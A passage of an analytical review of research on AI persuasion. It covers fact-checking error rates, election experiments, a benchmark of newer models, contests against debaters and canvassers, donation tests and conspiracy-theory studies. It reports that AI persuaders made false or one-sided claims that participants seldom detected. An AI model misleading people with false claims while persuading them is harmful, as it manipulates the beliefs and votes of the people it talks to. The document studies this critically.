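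Researchers can estimate these rates by checking some claims by hand, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If people examine 200 true claims and find that the checker flagged 10% of them, the margin of error alone means the real error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

A better method is for people to check random samples of both the claims the machine flagged and the claims it passed, drawn from the conversations of interest. For example, suppose the machine flagged 19% of all claims, and people who checked 200 flagged and 200 passed claims found that 54% of the flagged ones and 3% of the passed ones were false. The estimated error rate would be 0.19 × 0.54 + 0.81 × 0.03, or 12.7%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. At ten minutes a claim, this takes 67 hours, which is affordable for a study with tens of thousands of paid participants. Checkers also make mistakes,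 so more than one person should check each claim.

### Comparing chatbots with an imperfect checker

Many of the most important findings are comparisons, such as the drop in the March GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62% under the information prompt. If the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates in both conditions, the real difference is larger than the measured one. With the assumed rates of 80% and 10%, the flagged shares of 22% and 38% become real error rates of 17% and 40%, so the gap grows from 16 points to 23.

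The checker may make mistakes at different rates in the two conditions, though, because evidence is harder to find for the little-known facts that the information prompt tends to produce. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of true claims in ordinary conversations but 25% in fact-heavy ones. The estimated error rate in the fact-heavy conversations then falls from 40% to 24%, and most of the gap disappears. The whole gap would disappear if the checker wrongly flagged about 29% of true claims in those conversations. That seems high, but only a separate hand check of each condition could rule it out.

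In the experiments with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues ran every persuader's messages, human or AI, through the same two-stage fact-checking pipeline. This is fairer than using separate checkers for people and AI, but people typing against the clock may still write "rents shot up" where a chatbot writes "rents rose by 14%", and a checker may score the vague version more leniently.

### Why numbers are hard to check

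Statistics are among the hardest claims for a machine to check. To test the 31% fall in permits, a checker has to find two numbers from the right city and years, make sure both measure the same thing, and calculate the change. A page that mentions Norbridge, permits and a 31% fall looks like support even if the figure covers only one district.

Research teams compete every year at CheckThat!, a set of shared fact-checking tasks. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) cites recent studies showing that language models still have more trouble with numerical claims than with others. In the 2026 task, teams work with 8,000 English claims that contain quantities or dates, and try to improve results by letting models reason more before they answer.

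*NumPert* (2025) tested fact-checking models by taking claims with their evidence, altering the numbers and seeing whether the models still reached the right verdict. All the leading models tested were highly vulnerable, particularly when the number was hidden or negative. A checker that gives the same verdict with the number hidden is probably matching topics rather than comparing figures. That is a serious weakness for checking chatbots, whose errors may well consist of a wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026) found similar weaknesses, but training models on deliberately altered claims made them much less likely to fail. It still advises treating a model's verdict as an aid to a human decision.

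Often the evidence for a claim has to be calculated from a database, such as a city's full register of permits, because no article contains it. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on such claims, using 80 real databases. The evidence could run to millions of records across several tables, and more than half of the models scored below 55%. No model can read that much data line by line, so it has to write a program to do the calculation. The UK checker had web search, but its instructions didn't cover calculating anything from raw data.

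These results don't translate directly into an error rate for the UK study. Test sets built from fact-checking websites contain claims somebody found worth disputing, while chatbots also make many dull claims that are easy to confirm. The models in these tests have newer and stronger successors, but the UK checker, which ran in April and May 2025, was older than most of them.

### Other ways the check goes wrong

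A web search finds whatever people have published, including campaign material. If a landlords' association publishes the 12% figure and ten news sites repeat it, a checker may count ten sources where there is only one. The UK instructions were to use "trustworthy, accurate sources" and provide links, which at least lets a person see what the score is based on. A stricter remedy is to allow only official statistics and published research, but then more claims will have no evidence for or against them. Neither remedy removes any political leaning in the checker itself.

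Official figures also change as statistics offices revise their first estimates, sometimes by enough to turn a rise into a fall. The UK conversations began in December 2024 but the checking only started the following April, so a chatbot could have quoted the best figure available and lost points because of a later revision. Recording the date of each conversation and telling the checker to judge each claim as of that date would help. The checker can change too, when its developer updates the model. Rerunning the same few hundred claims with every batch would reveal such changes, and might have explained why the same GPT-4o scored 9 points higher in the third UK experiment than in the second.

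Some claims are hard to score because their terms can be defined in more than one way. Whether Norbridge lost 12% of its rental homes may depend on whether empty flats count, and two honest sources can give different answers. If only a single score is allowed, the checker has to choose one answer or give a score in between. The 2025 CheckThat! task allowed a third verdict, "conflicting", alongside true and false. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), one team's entry, describes the evidence as frequently noisy, only partly relevant or even contradictory. The extra label describes such cases more accurately than a score of 50, but researchers still have to decide how to count conflicting claims in an error rate.

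A checker may also make the same errors as the model it checks. In the UK study, GPT-4o extracted the claims, a search version of GPT-4o scored them, and versions of GPT-4o had held nearly half of the conversations. Two models with similar training can produce the same wrong number, and searching only helps if the checker gives the search results more weight than what it learned in training. The scores did not simply favour GPT-4o, since its March version scored lower for accuracy than GPT-4.5. Costello and colleagues reduced the risk of shared errors by using Sonar Pro, a search model from a different company, Perplexity, to score claims made by GPT-4o.

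Using several checkers from different developers gives more assurance, but their agreement can be misleading because they may make the same mistakes. Costello and colleagues used five models for a different task, judging whether social media posts supported a conspiracy theory, and took the middle score. The models' scores correlated with one another at 0.92 on average, but the middle score correlated with a human's at only 0.77. The sample the human scored was designed to be a hard test, which explains some of the gap.

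A checker may find nothing about a claim because the study was invented, or because the figure is real but comes from a report that was never put online. The UK instructions asked for a number and had no separate option for "can't tell", so a checker may give 50 to express doubt. The UK rule counts a 50 as inaccurate, while the rule Costello and colleagues used counts it as not false. A separate "no evidence" verdict would avoid this if models used it properly, but Theologitis and colleagues found that both commercial and open models have trouble indicating when the evidence can't settle a claim.

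Researchers can at least report a range. If a search supports 75 claims out of 100, contradicts 10 and finds nothing on 15, the error rate is between 10% and 25%, depending on how many of the 15 are false. The range would probably be widest for chatbots instructed to find little-known facts.

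## Election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland

Many participants in the UK experiments had probably given little thought to the policy they discussed. Voters usually know far more about the main candidates in a national election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could still change their minds, using experiments before three national elections and one state ballot measure. Preferences shifted in every experiment, by much more in some than in others. In all three countries, the AI arguing for the right-leaning candidate had lower accuracy scores than the AI arguing for the opposing candidate.

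### The four experiments

| Vote | Participants | What the AI argued for |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | Kamala Harris or Donald Trump |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, 2024 | 501 | Legalizing psychedelic drugs, or keeping them illegal |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki |

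In all three countries, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI supporting one candidate or the other. Participants picked the policy issue that mattered most to them and wrote down their views on it. They then had a three-round conversation with the AI, which had instructions to be respectful and fact-based. Some US participants discussed a personal quality, such as trustworthiness, instead of a policy. Before and after the conversation, all participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other.

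The US participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers told them it was neutral. This comes from the referees' reports and the authors' replies, which *Nature* published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) suggests instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This matters because voters may be more wary of a chatbot that openly works for a campaign.

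### How far preferences moved

The three candidate experiments had no control group, so their main result is the gap between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the other's. If each AI moves its group by 5 points, in opposite directions, the gap is 10 points.

The gap was 10.0 points in Canada (95% interval 7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2), with each AI moving people about 5 points from their first rating. The UK study's average effect of 9.4 points compares one persuading AI with a control group, so a single AI shifted people only about half as much in Canada and Poland as in the UK.

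In the US the gap was 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7). It was about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 2.0 when it was about a candidate's character. Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the gap was smaller than elsewhere. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and a two-party contest may leave less room for opinions to shift. The US chatbots also had the confusing task of winning over the other candidate's supporters while discouraging them from voting. The researchers dropped that second instruction in Canada.

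People's stated voting intentions changed too. Compared with participants who had talked to the opposing AI, the share who said they would vote for the AI's candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher in the US, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), who had both refereed the paper, put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*. Another referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a scale would matter in an election full of competing messages. The researchers did not measure actual votes, and they told participants about the experiment before election day to avoid influencing the result.

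The Massachusetts study did have a control group for people with strong views, in which the AI argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of legalization became 14.8 points more supportive than the control group after an AI argued for it. Strong supporters became 5.6 points less supportive after an AI argued against it. Among the 193 people with less extreme views, the gap between the two opposing AIs was 22.7 points, nearly eight times the gap in the presidential election. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, and the true value of the 14.8-point estimate could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

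### Whether the effect lasted

Lin and colleagues contacted the US participants again after an average of 41 days, and 84% took part. They report that slightly more than a third of the original effect remained, but this figure is a correlation between each person's change during the conversation and their change at follow-up. For every point people had moved during the conversation, they were on average 0.34 points from their starting position at follow-up (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44).

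Imprecise ratings could produce such a figure on their own. Suppose someone's real preference is 20, but they carelessly answer 30 the first time and 20 both later times. The data would then show a 10-point change that lasted a month, although the AI changed nothing. The researchers adjusted for the first rating, but even with that adjustment, their calculation would give a figure just under 0.5 if nobody's opinion changed and all three ratings contained small errors of the same size. The researchers tested their method on simulated data, but they assumed that the first rating was exact.

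Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem. The gap between them had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size, less than one point, and could easily have been due to chance. People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5), but support for Trump showed no matching difference. The UK study, which compared its participants with a control group after a month, is better evidence that some of the effect can last.

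### Telling the AI to avoid facts

In a randomly chosen subset of the Canadian and Polish conversations, the AI had instructions to stay general and avoid specific facts about the candidates. It wrote fluent messages that contained few claims that could be checked. One message compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a skilled gardener.

| | Gap with ordinary instructions (points) | Gap without facts (points) | Reduction (95% interval) |
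|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) |
| Poland | 9.9 | 2.2 | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |

Because the assignment was random, the instruction must have caused most or all of this drop, but it is less certain that the missing facts did. One referee called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing" because it also ruled out rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking. The authors replied with sample messages showing that the AI still made arguments, and with an analysis showing that facts had almost disappeared from them. But the same analysis showed that the AI also answered likely objections less often and asked fewer thought-provoking questions. The experiment therefore shows that removing facts together with much of the reasoning makes an AI less persuasive. An AI that reasoned carefully without statistics might do better than the one tested here.

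In Poland, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after talking with the pro-Nawrocki AI that avoided facts. Lin and colleagues say the AI caused this, but random errors in the ratings also tend to pull the average down when people start near 100 and have little room to move up. The researchers explain some falls in voting likelihood this way, and without a control group they can't rule it out here.

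### Coding 27 persuasion strategies

The researchers also looked for features that the most persuasive conversations shared. They listed 27 strategies, including storytelling, politeness, name-calling and stirring up anger. Fifteen came from a review of earlier research and 16 from OpenAI's o1 model, with four on both lists. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then scored how much each conversation used each strategy, as 0, 0.5 or 1.

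Vargiu and Nai note that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. This is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned the 27 strategies.

Such a correlation can mislead, as the results on personalization show. In the US, the AI was more persuasive in conversations where it responded closely to the person's own arguments. But when the researchers in Poland told some chatbots, chosen at random, not to personalize, the gap shrank by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. The 95% interval runs from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase, so personalization could still matter a lot.

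Vargiu and Nai objected as referees that the AI's politeness and use of facts were unsurprising, because it had instructions to be polite and factual. The researchers responded by pointing to another group of participants in Poland, whose AI was told to persuade but not how. That AI used much the same strategies, though it told fewer stories, and was not detectably more or less persuasive.

### Lower accuracy for right-leaning candidates

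To measure accuracy, Lin and colleagues had a search model from Perplexity score the AI's messages from 0 to 100. In the US, pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower than pro-Harris ones. With ordinary instructions, the AI supporting the right-leaning candidate scored about 6 points lower in Poland and about 2 points lower in Canada. Random assignment gave both AIs in each country a similar mix of voters and issues, so the differences come from how the AIs argued or how the Perplexity model scored them.

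Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have learned unbalanced knowledge. A model that has read a smaller amount of reliable material supporting one candidate would have less to draw on when arguing for them. The researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the US participants, and every model scored lower when arguing for Trump, by about 49 points on average. The AI used in the experiment, which could search the web, had a smaller gap of about 35 points in its first messages. The smaller gap is consistent with missing knowledge being part of the problem, but the AI used in the experiment differed from the other models in more than web access. These comparisons don't test the training data directly.

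An AI has to stretch the truth more when its candidate's record doesn't fit well with what the voter wants. One pro-Trump message suggested that his economic policies could help businesses develop cleaner technologies, and it scored 20 for accuracy because his administration had rolled back over 100 environmental rules. A pro-Harris message scored 25 for praising her consistency on issues such as healthcare, where she had changed her position. If the issues voters cared about most happened to suit Harris better, the pro-Trump AI would have had to stretch the truth more often. In Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a policy rather than a candidate, the two sides were about equally accurate.

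*Bias in the checker.* The checker's explanations show that it penalized more than false claims:

| Candidate | What the message said | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | School choice helps children, such as the son of a named woman in Las Vegas | 20 | Leaves out criticism of the policy |
| Trump | His tax reforms led to strong growth | 25 | Growth had begun under Obama |
| Harris | She supports Medicare for All | 25 | She no longer supported it |
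| Harris | She is open about her policies, unlike Trump | 0 | Subjective and heavily biased |

Only the Medicare claim is a plain factual error. The others lost points mainly for being one-sided or leaving something out, which are faults in the argument as a whole. The explanation for the school-choice score doesn't address whether the woman in Las Vegas exists. A score like this can't be converted into a share of false claims or compared with the 81% accuracy in the UK study.

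A result from Canada points the same way. The instruction to avoid facts lowered accuracy scores by about 5 points, and widened the gap between the candidates from about 2 points to about 7. Vague praise contains few facts to get wrong, so the checker was probably penalizing something else. (In Poland, the same instruction made little difference to either.)

In one of two checks on the scoring, the researchers compared Perplexity's ratings of 207 online articles with those of three professional fact-checkers. The correlation was 0.79, higher than the 0.62 between the professionals. But these were articles that Facebook had flagged for checking, not chatbot messages, and the test used a different Perplexity model from the one that scored the US conversations. It also didn't show whether Perplexity's ratings were equally fair to both parties.

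Second, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans rated how far they agreed with the checker's verdicts on 80 messages from the US experiment. The average rating for every message leaned towards agreement, and the overall mean was 4.37 on a six-point scale. This is better evidence against a strong bias, but the raters saw the verdict before judging it and may have gone along with a plausible explanation. The overall mean could also hide a party split, since it would be about the same if Democrats averaged 5.4 and Republicans 3.3. The test with 12 other models can't rule out bias either, because the same checker scored them all.

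No referee disputed the accuracy gap. The closest objection came from one who asked whether anyone can fact-check a claim such as "Trump managed COVID well." The authors added examples in reply. They label the accuracy analysis exploratory, meaning that they had not planned it in advance.

A slight bias in the checker could explain the whole Canadian gap and perhaps the Polish one. Only a much stronger bias could explain the whole US gap, so at least part of it is probably real. But three right-leaning candidates are too few to conclude that AI is generally less accurate when it argues for the right.

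The AI arguing for Trump was less accurate than the one arguing for Harris and, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both this study and the UK one, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The evidence fits that view, but the researchers did not randomly vary how accurate the AI was.

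### A benchmark of seven newer models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people. The models argued about a $15 federal minimum wage or about lower, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The main measure was the share of people who ended up on the AI's side, compared with a control group. The effects below are percentage-point differences in that share, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 scale.

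On tuition, the AI raised support by 20.3 points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The minimum-wage video failed to play, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study, compared with 13.6 for the AI. In that earlier study, an older Claude model had been no more persuasive than the advertisement. The comparison favours the AI in that a typical conversation took much longer than the video and contained more than 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign would also find it easier to show people a short video than to get them to chat with a bot.

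Claude was the most persuasive model in both rounds of the benchmark and Grok was generally the least, with GPT and Gemini in between. In the second round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the minds of 16.7% of people on the minimum wage, after subtracting the control group, and Grok 4 changed 10.7%. Differences between models ranked next to each other were often small enough to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues found no clear differences between models in Canada or Poland, but their margins of error were about 6 points, too wide to detect differences of this size.

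Chen and colleagues also used the same information prompt as the UK study, and on average it made no difference:

| Model | Effect with plain prompt | Effect with information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| *November 2025* | | | |
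| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

The researchers conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT, but the gains for Claude and Grok are within the margin of error. The evidence for the drop in GPT is stronger, partly because it appeared in both rounds with different models.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the conflict with earlier work. The first is that they tested different models. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the prompt helped all three OpenAI models in the third UK experiment and hurt the two newer ones. One clue is that GPT-5 with the plain prompt was unusually likely to urge people to act, for instance by signing a petition. Of the ten strategies the researchers rated, this had the strongest link with opinion change, while citing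 sources and numbers had almost none. The information prompt may have pushed GPT-5 away from a persuasive style. But the link is another correlation, and people who have already changed their minds may be more likely to ask what they can do.

Their second explanation is that forbidding an AI to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make it worse at arguing in general, which the referee also suspected. But both results could be right if a model already uses plenty of evidence by default. Taking the evidence away could then make it much less persuasive, while asking for more adds nothing. This can't explain the conflict with the UK study, which used the same prompt to add facts and found a clear gain.

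The choice of issues might explain the difference. The UK study covered 707 positions, many of them obscure, while the benchmark covered two that Americans have argued about for years. Extra facts may help less when people have already heard most of them, which would also fit the small effects in the race between Harris and Trump. Testing the same models on both familiar and obscure issues would show whether this is the reason.

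## AI against elite debaters and professional canvassers

Earlier experiments changed the chatbot's instructions to add or remove facts from its arguments. In the 2026 study with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues instead limited how much the AI could write and how quickly it could reply. Under these limits, the AI made about a third as many claims, and its lead over the best-prepared human persuaders disappeared.

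### The human persuaders

The study consisted of four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three covered ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for one of these positions, and were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI was one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it followed the strategy behind the information prompt in the earlier UK experiments.

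| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
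| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | The same again, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

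All but the random group competed for a top prize of £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. Lack of effort therefore probably doesn't explain the AI's lead. That lead was well outside the margin of error over both the debaters (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1 points) and the canvassers (4.3 to 7.5).

The coached debaters were members of the original group who returned for the second experiment. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI, showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and generated what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval from 0.5 lower to 2.5 higher). Measured against the AI in the same experiment,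 the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 behind after it. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for one person, a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. Each debater had only about 20 conversations, so the researchers adjusted individual results towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If everyone were exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would be expected by chance.

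The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points for those at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th. Perhaps people who know little find it harder to resist a long list of facts, though they may just have more to learn.

The rules of the chat put the humans at a disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing until the other person had replied, so they had to type out their research during the conversation. The researchers banned pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers full of statistics.

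Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that the AI won but calls such set-ups "quite contrived". Linch thinks AI is probably still less persuasive than a typical professional in the real world, where its visible influence has been much smaller than these results suggest. Linch also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, mostly of older models, that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and language models.

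### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, some participants talked with an AI that had to write and reply at about the debaters' pace. The targets were 51 words a message and a wait of 92 seconds. The wait was easy to impose, but the models kept to word limits only loosely, so the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

new target = (51 − *p* × *m*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected and *m* is the model's average message length so far. If a model has averaged 60 words after 40% of the conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's, but the average lengths ended up close.

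| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | about 61 |
| Wait for a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds | about 95 seconds before coaching |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Persuasive effect (points) | 13.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The debaters' word and claim counts are estimates based on their gains after coaching, which were 9.8 words per message (19%) and 1.6 claims per conversation (54%).

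With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval from 1.7 behind to 1.6 ahead). Random assignment makes it very likely that the limits caused the drop, but the limits changed several things at once. The number of claims fell by about 68%, messages became 81% shorter, and each reply took a minute and a half longer. Over six replies, the added delay comes to about nine minutes, long enough for people to lose interest. Shorter messages also leave less room to explain a claim or answer an objection.

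The limits also lowered participants' ratings of the strength of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned, each by about 11.8 points. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human. Hackenburg and colleagues take the larger drops as evidence that the limits mainly removed information. That is reasonable, but such ratings may again partly result from persuasion.

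The coached debaters' results suggest the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters in messages of similar length, but was no more persuasive. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims to the restricted AI's 12, about 1.6 doublings, and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If claims alone produced that gain, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, well outside the margin of error. The debaters may have chosen better claims or connected them better, or the unrestricted AI may have gained much of its advantage from length and speed.

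An experiment would need to vary one thing at a time to separate these explanations. Two versions of the AI could write 300-word messages at the same reply speed, one making few claims and the other making many. A third could send 300-word messages after a 92-second wait.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed, and shortened its replies in some conversations without adding a delay. Telling GPT-4 to be as brief as possible cut its average output per conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and from 26.2 claims to 17.7. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short replies and by 10.9 with the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-4 had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

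So half the words seem to have been unnecessary, at least for debunking. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. If doubling the number of claims adds 2.6 points, cutting them from 26.2 to 17.7 would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, far too little to detect. Even the short version was much longer than the restricted AI's conversations, which ran to about 330 words over six replies.

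### Total claims and accurate claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 conditions, including different groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI. The average number of claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%.

The total number of claims can predict persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. For example, if two chatbots each make 40 claims and have an effect of 14 points, but 36 of the first chatbot's claims are accurate and only 20 of the second's, the total correctly predicts equal effects, while the number of accurate claims wrongly predicts a smaller effect for the second. If false claims didn't persuade people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

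This seems to conflict with the third of the earlier UK experiments, in which an extra false claim was associated with almost no gain. But the difference between 89% and 75% is weak evidence that false claims persuade. With only 13 points, and assuming they are independent, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 67% to 97% and for the second from about 36% to 92%. Those ranges overlap heavily. (A proper test of the difference would also have to allow for the fact that conditions with more claims usually have more accurate ones.)

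Measurement error could also produce a gap like this. The software only has to recognize claims to count them, but to count accurate claims it must also rate the accuracy of each one correctly. If it rates one model's claims too low and another's too high, the number of accurate claims will predict persuasion less well, even if only true claims persuade anyone.

As in the earlier UK experiments, persuaders who supply more claims may also argue better in other ways. The researchers report that the relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone, but this offers little reassurance because the first two experiments had only four such groups. With four groups, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

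The relationship also flattens as the number of claims rises. The 89% comes from measuring claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The earlier UK estimate of 0.30 points per claim would predict a gain of 7.5 points for the 25 claims that separate the restricted and unrestricted AI, but the actual difference was 4.2 points.

At least three explanations fit these results:

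- Participants weigh up the claims and find them convincing. A false claim can then persuade because it looks like evidence.
- Participants treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case or a knowledgeable partner, without weighing each one. This is the mental shortcut that Petty and Cacioppo described.
- The claims do little themselves, and something that usually comes with them, such as a longer or more complete answer, changes people's minds.

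An experiment could test whether people are persuaded by the strength of an AI's claims, the number of claims, or the length of the argument. One version would replace half of the AI's strong claims with true but nearly irrelevant ones, and another would replace them with padding. If people weigh the claims, both changes should make the AI less persuasive. If they respond to the number of claims, only the padding should make it less persuasive. If they respond to length, neither change should reduce its persuasiveness.

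### Whether people noticed the false claims

After the conversation, participants rated how much they felt their partner had made things up. These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that the fact-checking pipeline judged false. The correlation was 0.05, which means that differences in this share accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings.

Errors in the fact-checking probably weakened the correlation, but not by enough to change the result. Even if the machine's scores correlated with the correct ones at only 0.61, the rough estimate given earlier for ordinary messages, correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.05 to only 0.08. The ratings contain errors too, since people may mean different things by "making things up". The question also asked for an overall impression, so participants who suspected one claim about the cost of the monarchy but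 trusted the other 30 could not report that.

False claims were as strongly linked as true ones to people's sense of having learned something. That feeling is therefore a poor guide to how much someone has actually learned, although it was closely related to persuasion in the earlier UK experiments.

The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants gave their ratings before they had much chance to find out that a claim was wrong. People may become more cautious once they know a source has misled them.

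Human persuaders also made false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders on average, while others were far less accurate. Even a model that is more accurate than a debater can make more false claims if it makes more claims overall. For example, a debater who makes 5 claims with 80% accuracy makes one false claim, while an AI that makes 37 claims with 90% accuracy makes three or four false ones.

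### Donations and opinions months later

The fourth experiment tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could raise more money for the charity Save the Children than 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for it. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. In the June 2026 version of the study, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (95% interval 6.4 to 15.1).

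Linch objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real donations. People can give a few pence from a bonus they have just received more easily than they can make a monthly payment.

The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but the result doesn't show that giving many facts makes people donate. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that supplying information changed people's attitudes, but found no evidence that it led to actions such as signing petitions and donating. They also found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most led to the most action. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions didn't mention,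 and any of these could have contributed to the result.

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone from the four experiments to a follow-up survey. For the policy positions, the survey typically came ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and five months after it in the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk greatly. Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

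The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. Still, a large decline fits the one-month follow-up in the earlier UK experiments. Petty and Cacioppo's theory also predicts such a decline if people had relied on the number of claims. But the decline could also have occurred because people who had weighed the evidence carefully later forgot it or heard the other side's arguments.

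## Arguing for conspiracy theories, with and without an instruction to be truthful

In four studies with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory. A fact-checker can usually determine whether a conspiracy theory is true, but not which answer is right on the policy questions in the earlier experiments, such as whether to keep the monarchy. For example, NASA did not fake the moon landing, so if an argument persuades someone that it did, the argument fails on argument-level accuracy, even if every fact in it is true.

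The test is imperfect because participants chose the theories, which ranged from the Kennedy assassination to the origins of COVID-19. Some conspiracy theories are hard to rule out or have turned out to be true. The results are best read as averages over theories that mostly have little good evidence behind them.

### How the studies worked

Each participant described a theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75, and these ratings averaged about 55 in the first study. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. After sending up to ten messages, participants rated the theory again.

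The participants were all unsure, so they could be randomly assigned to either chatbot and still have room to change their minds. The results therefore don't cover committed believers or firm sceptics.

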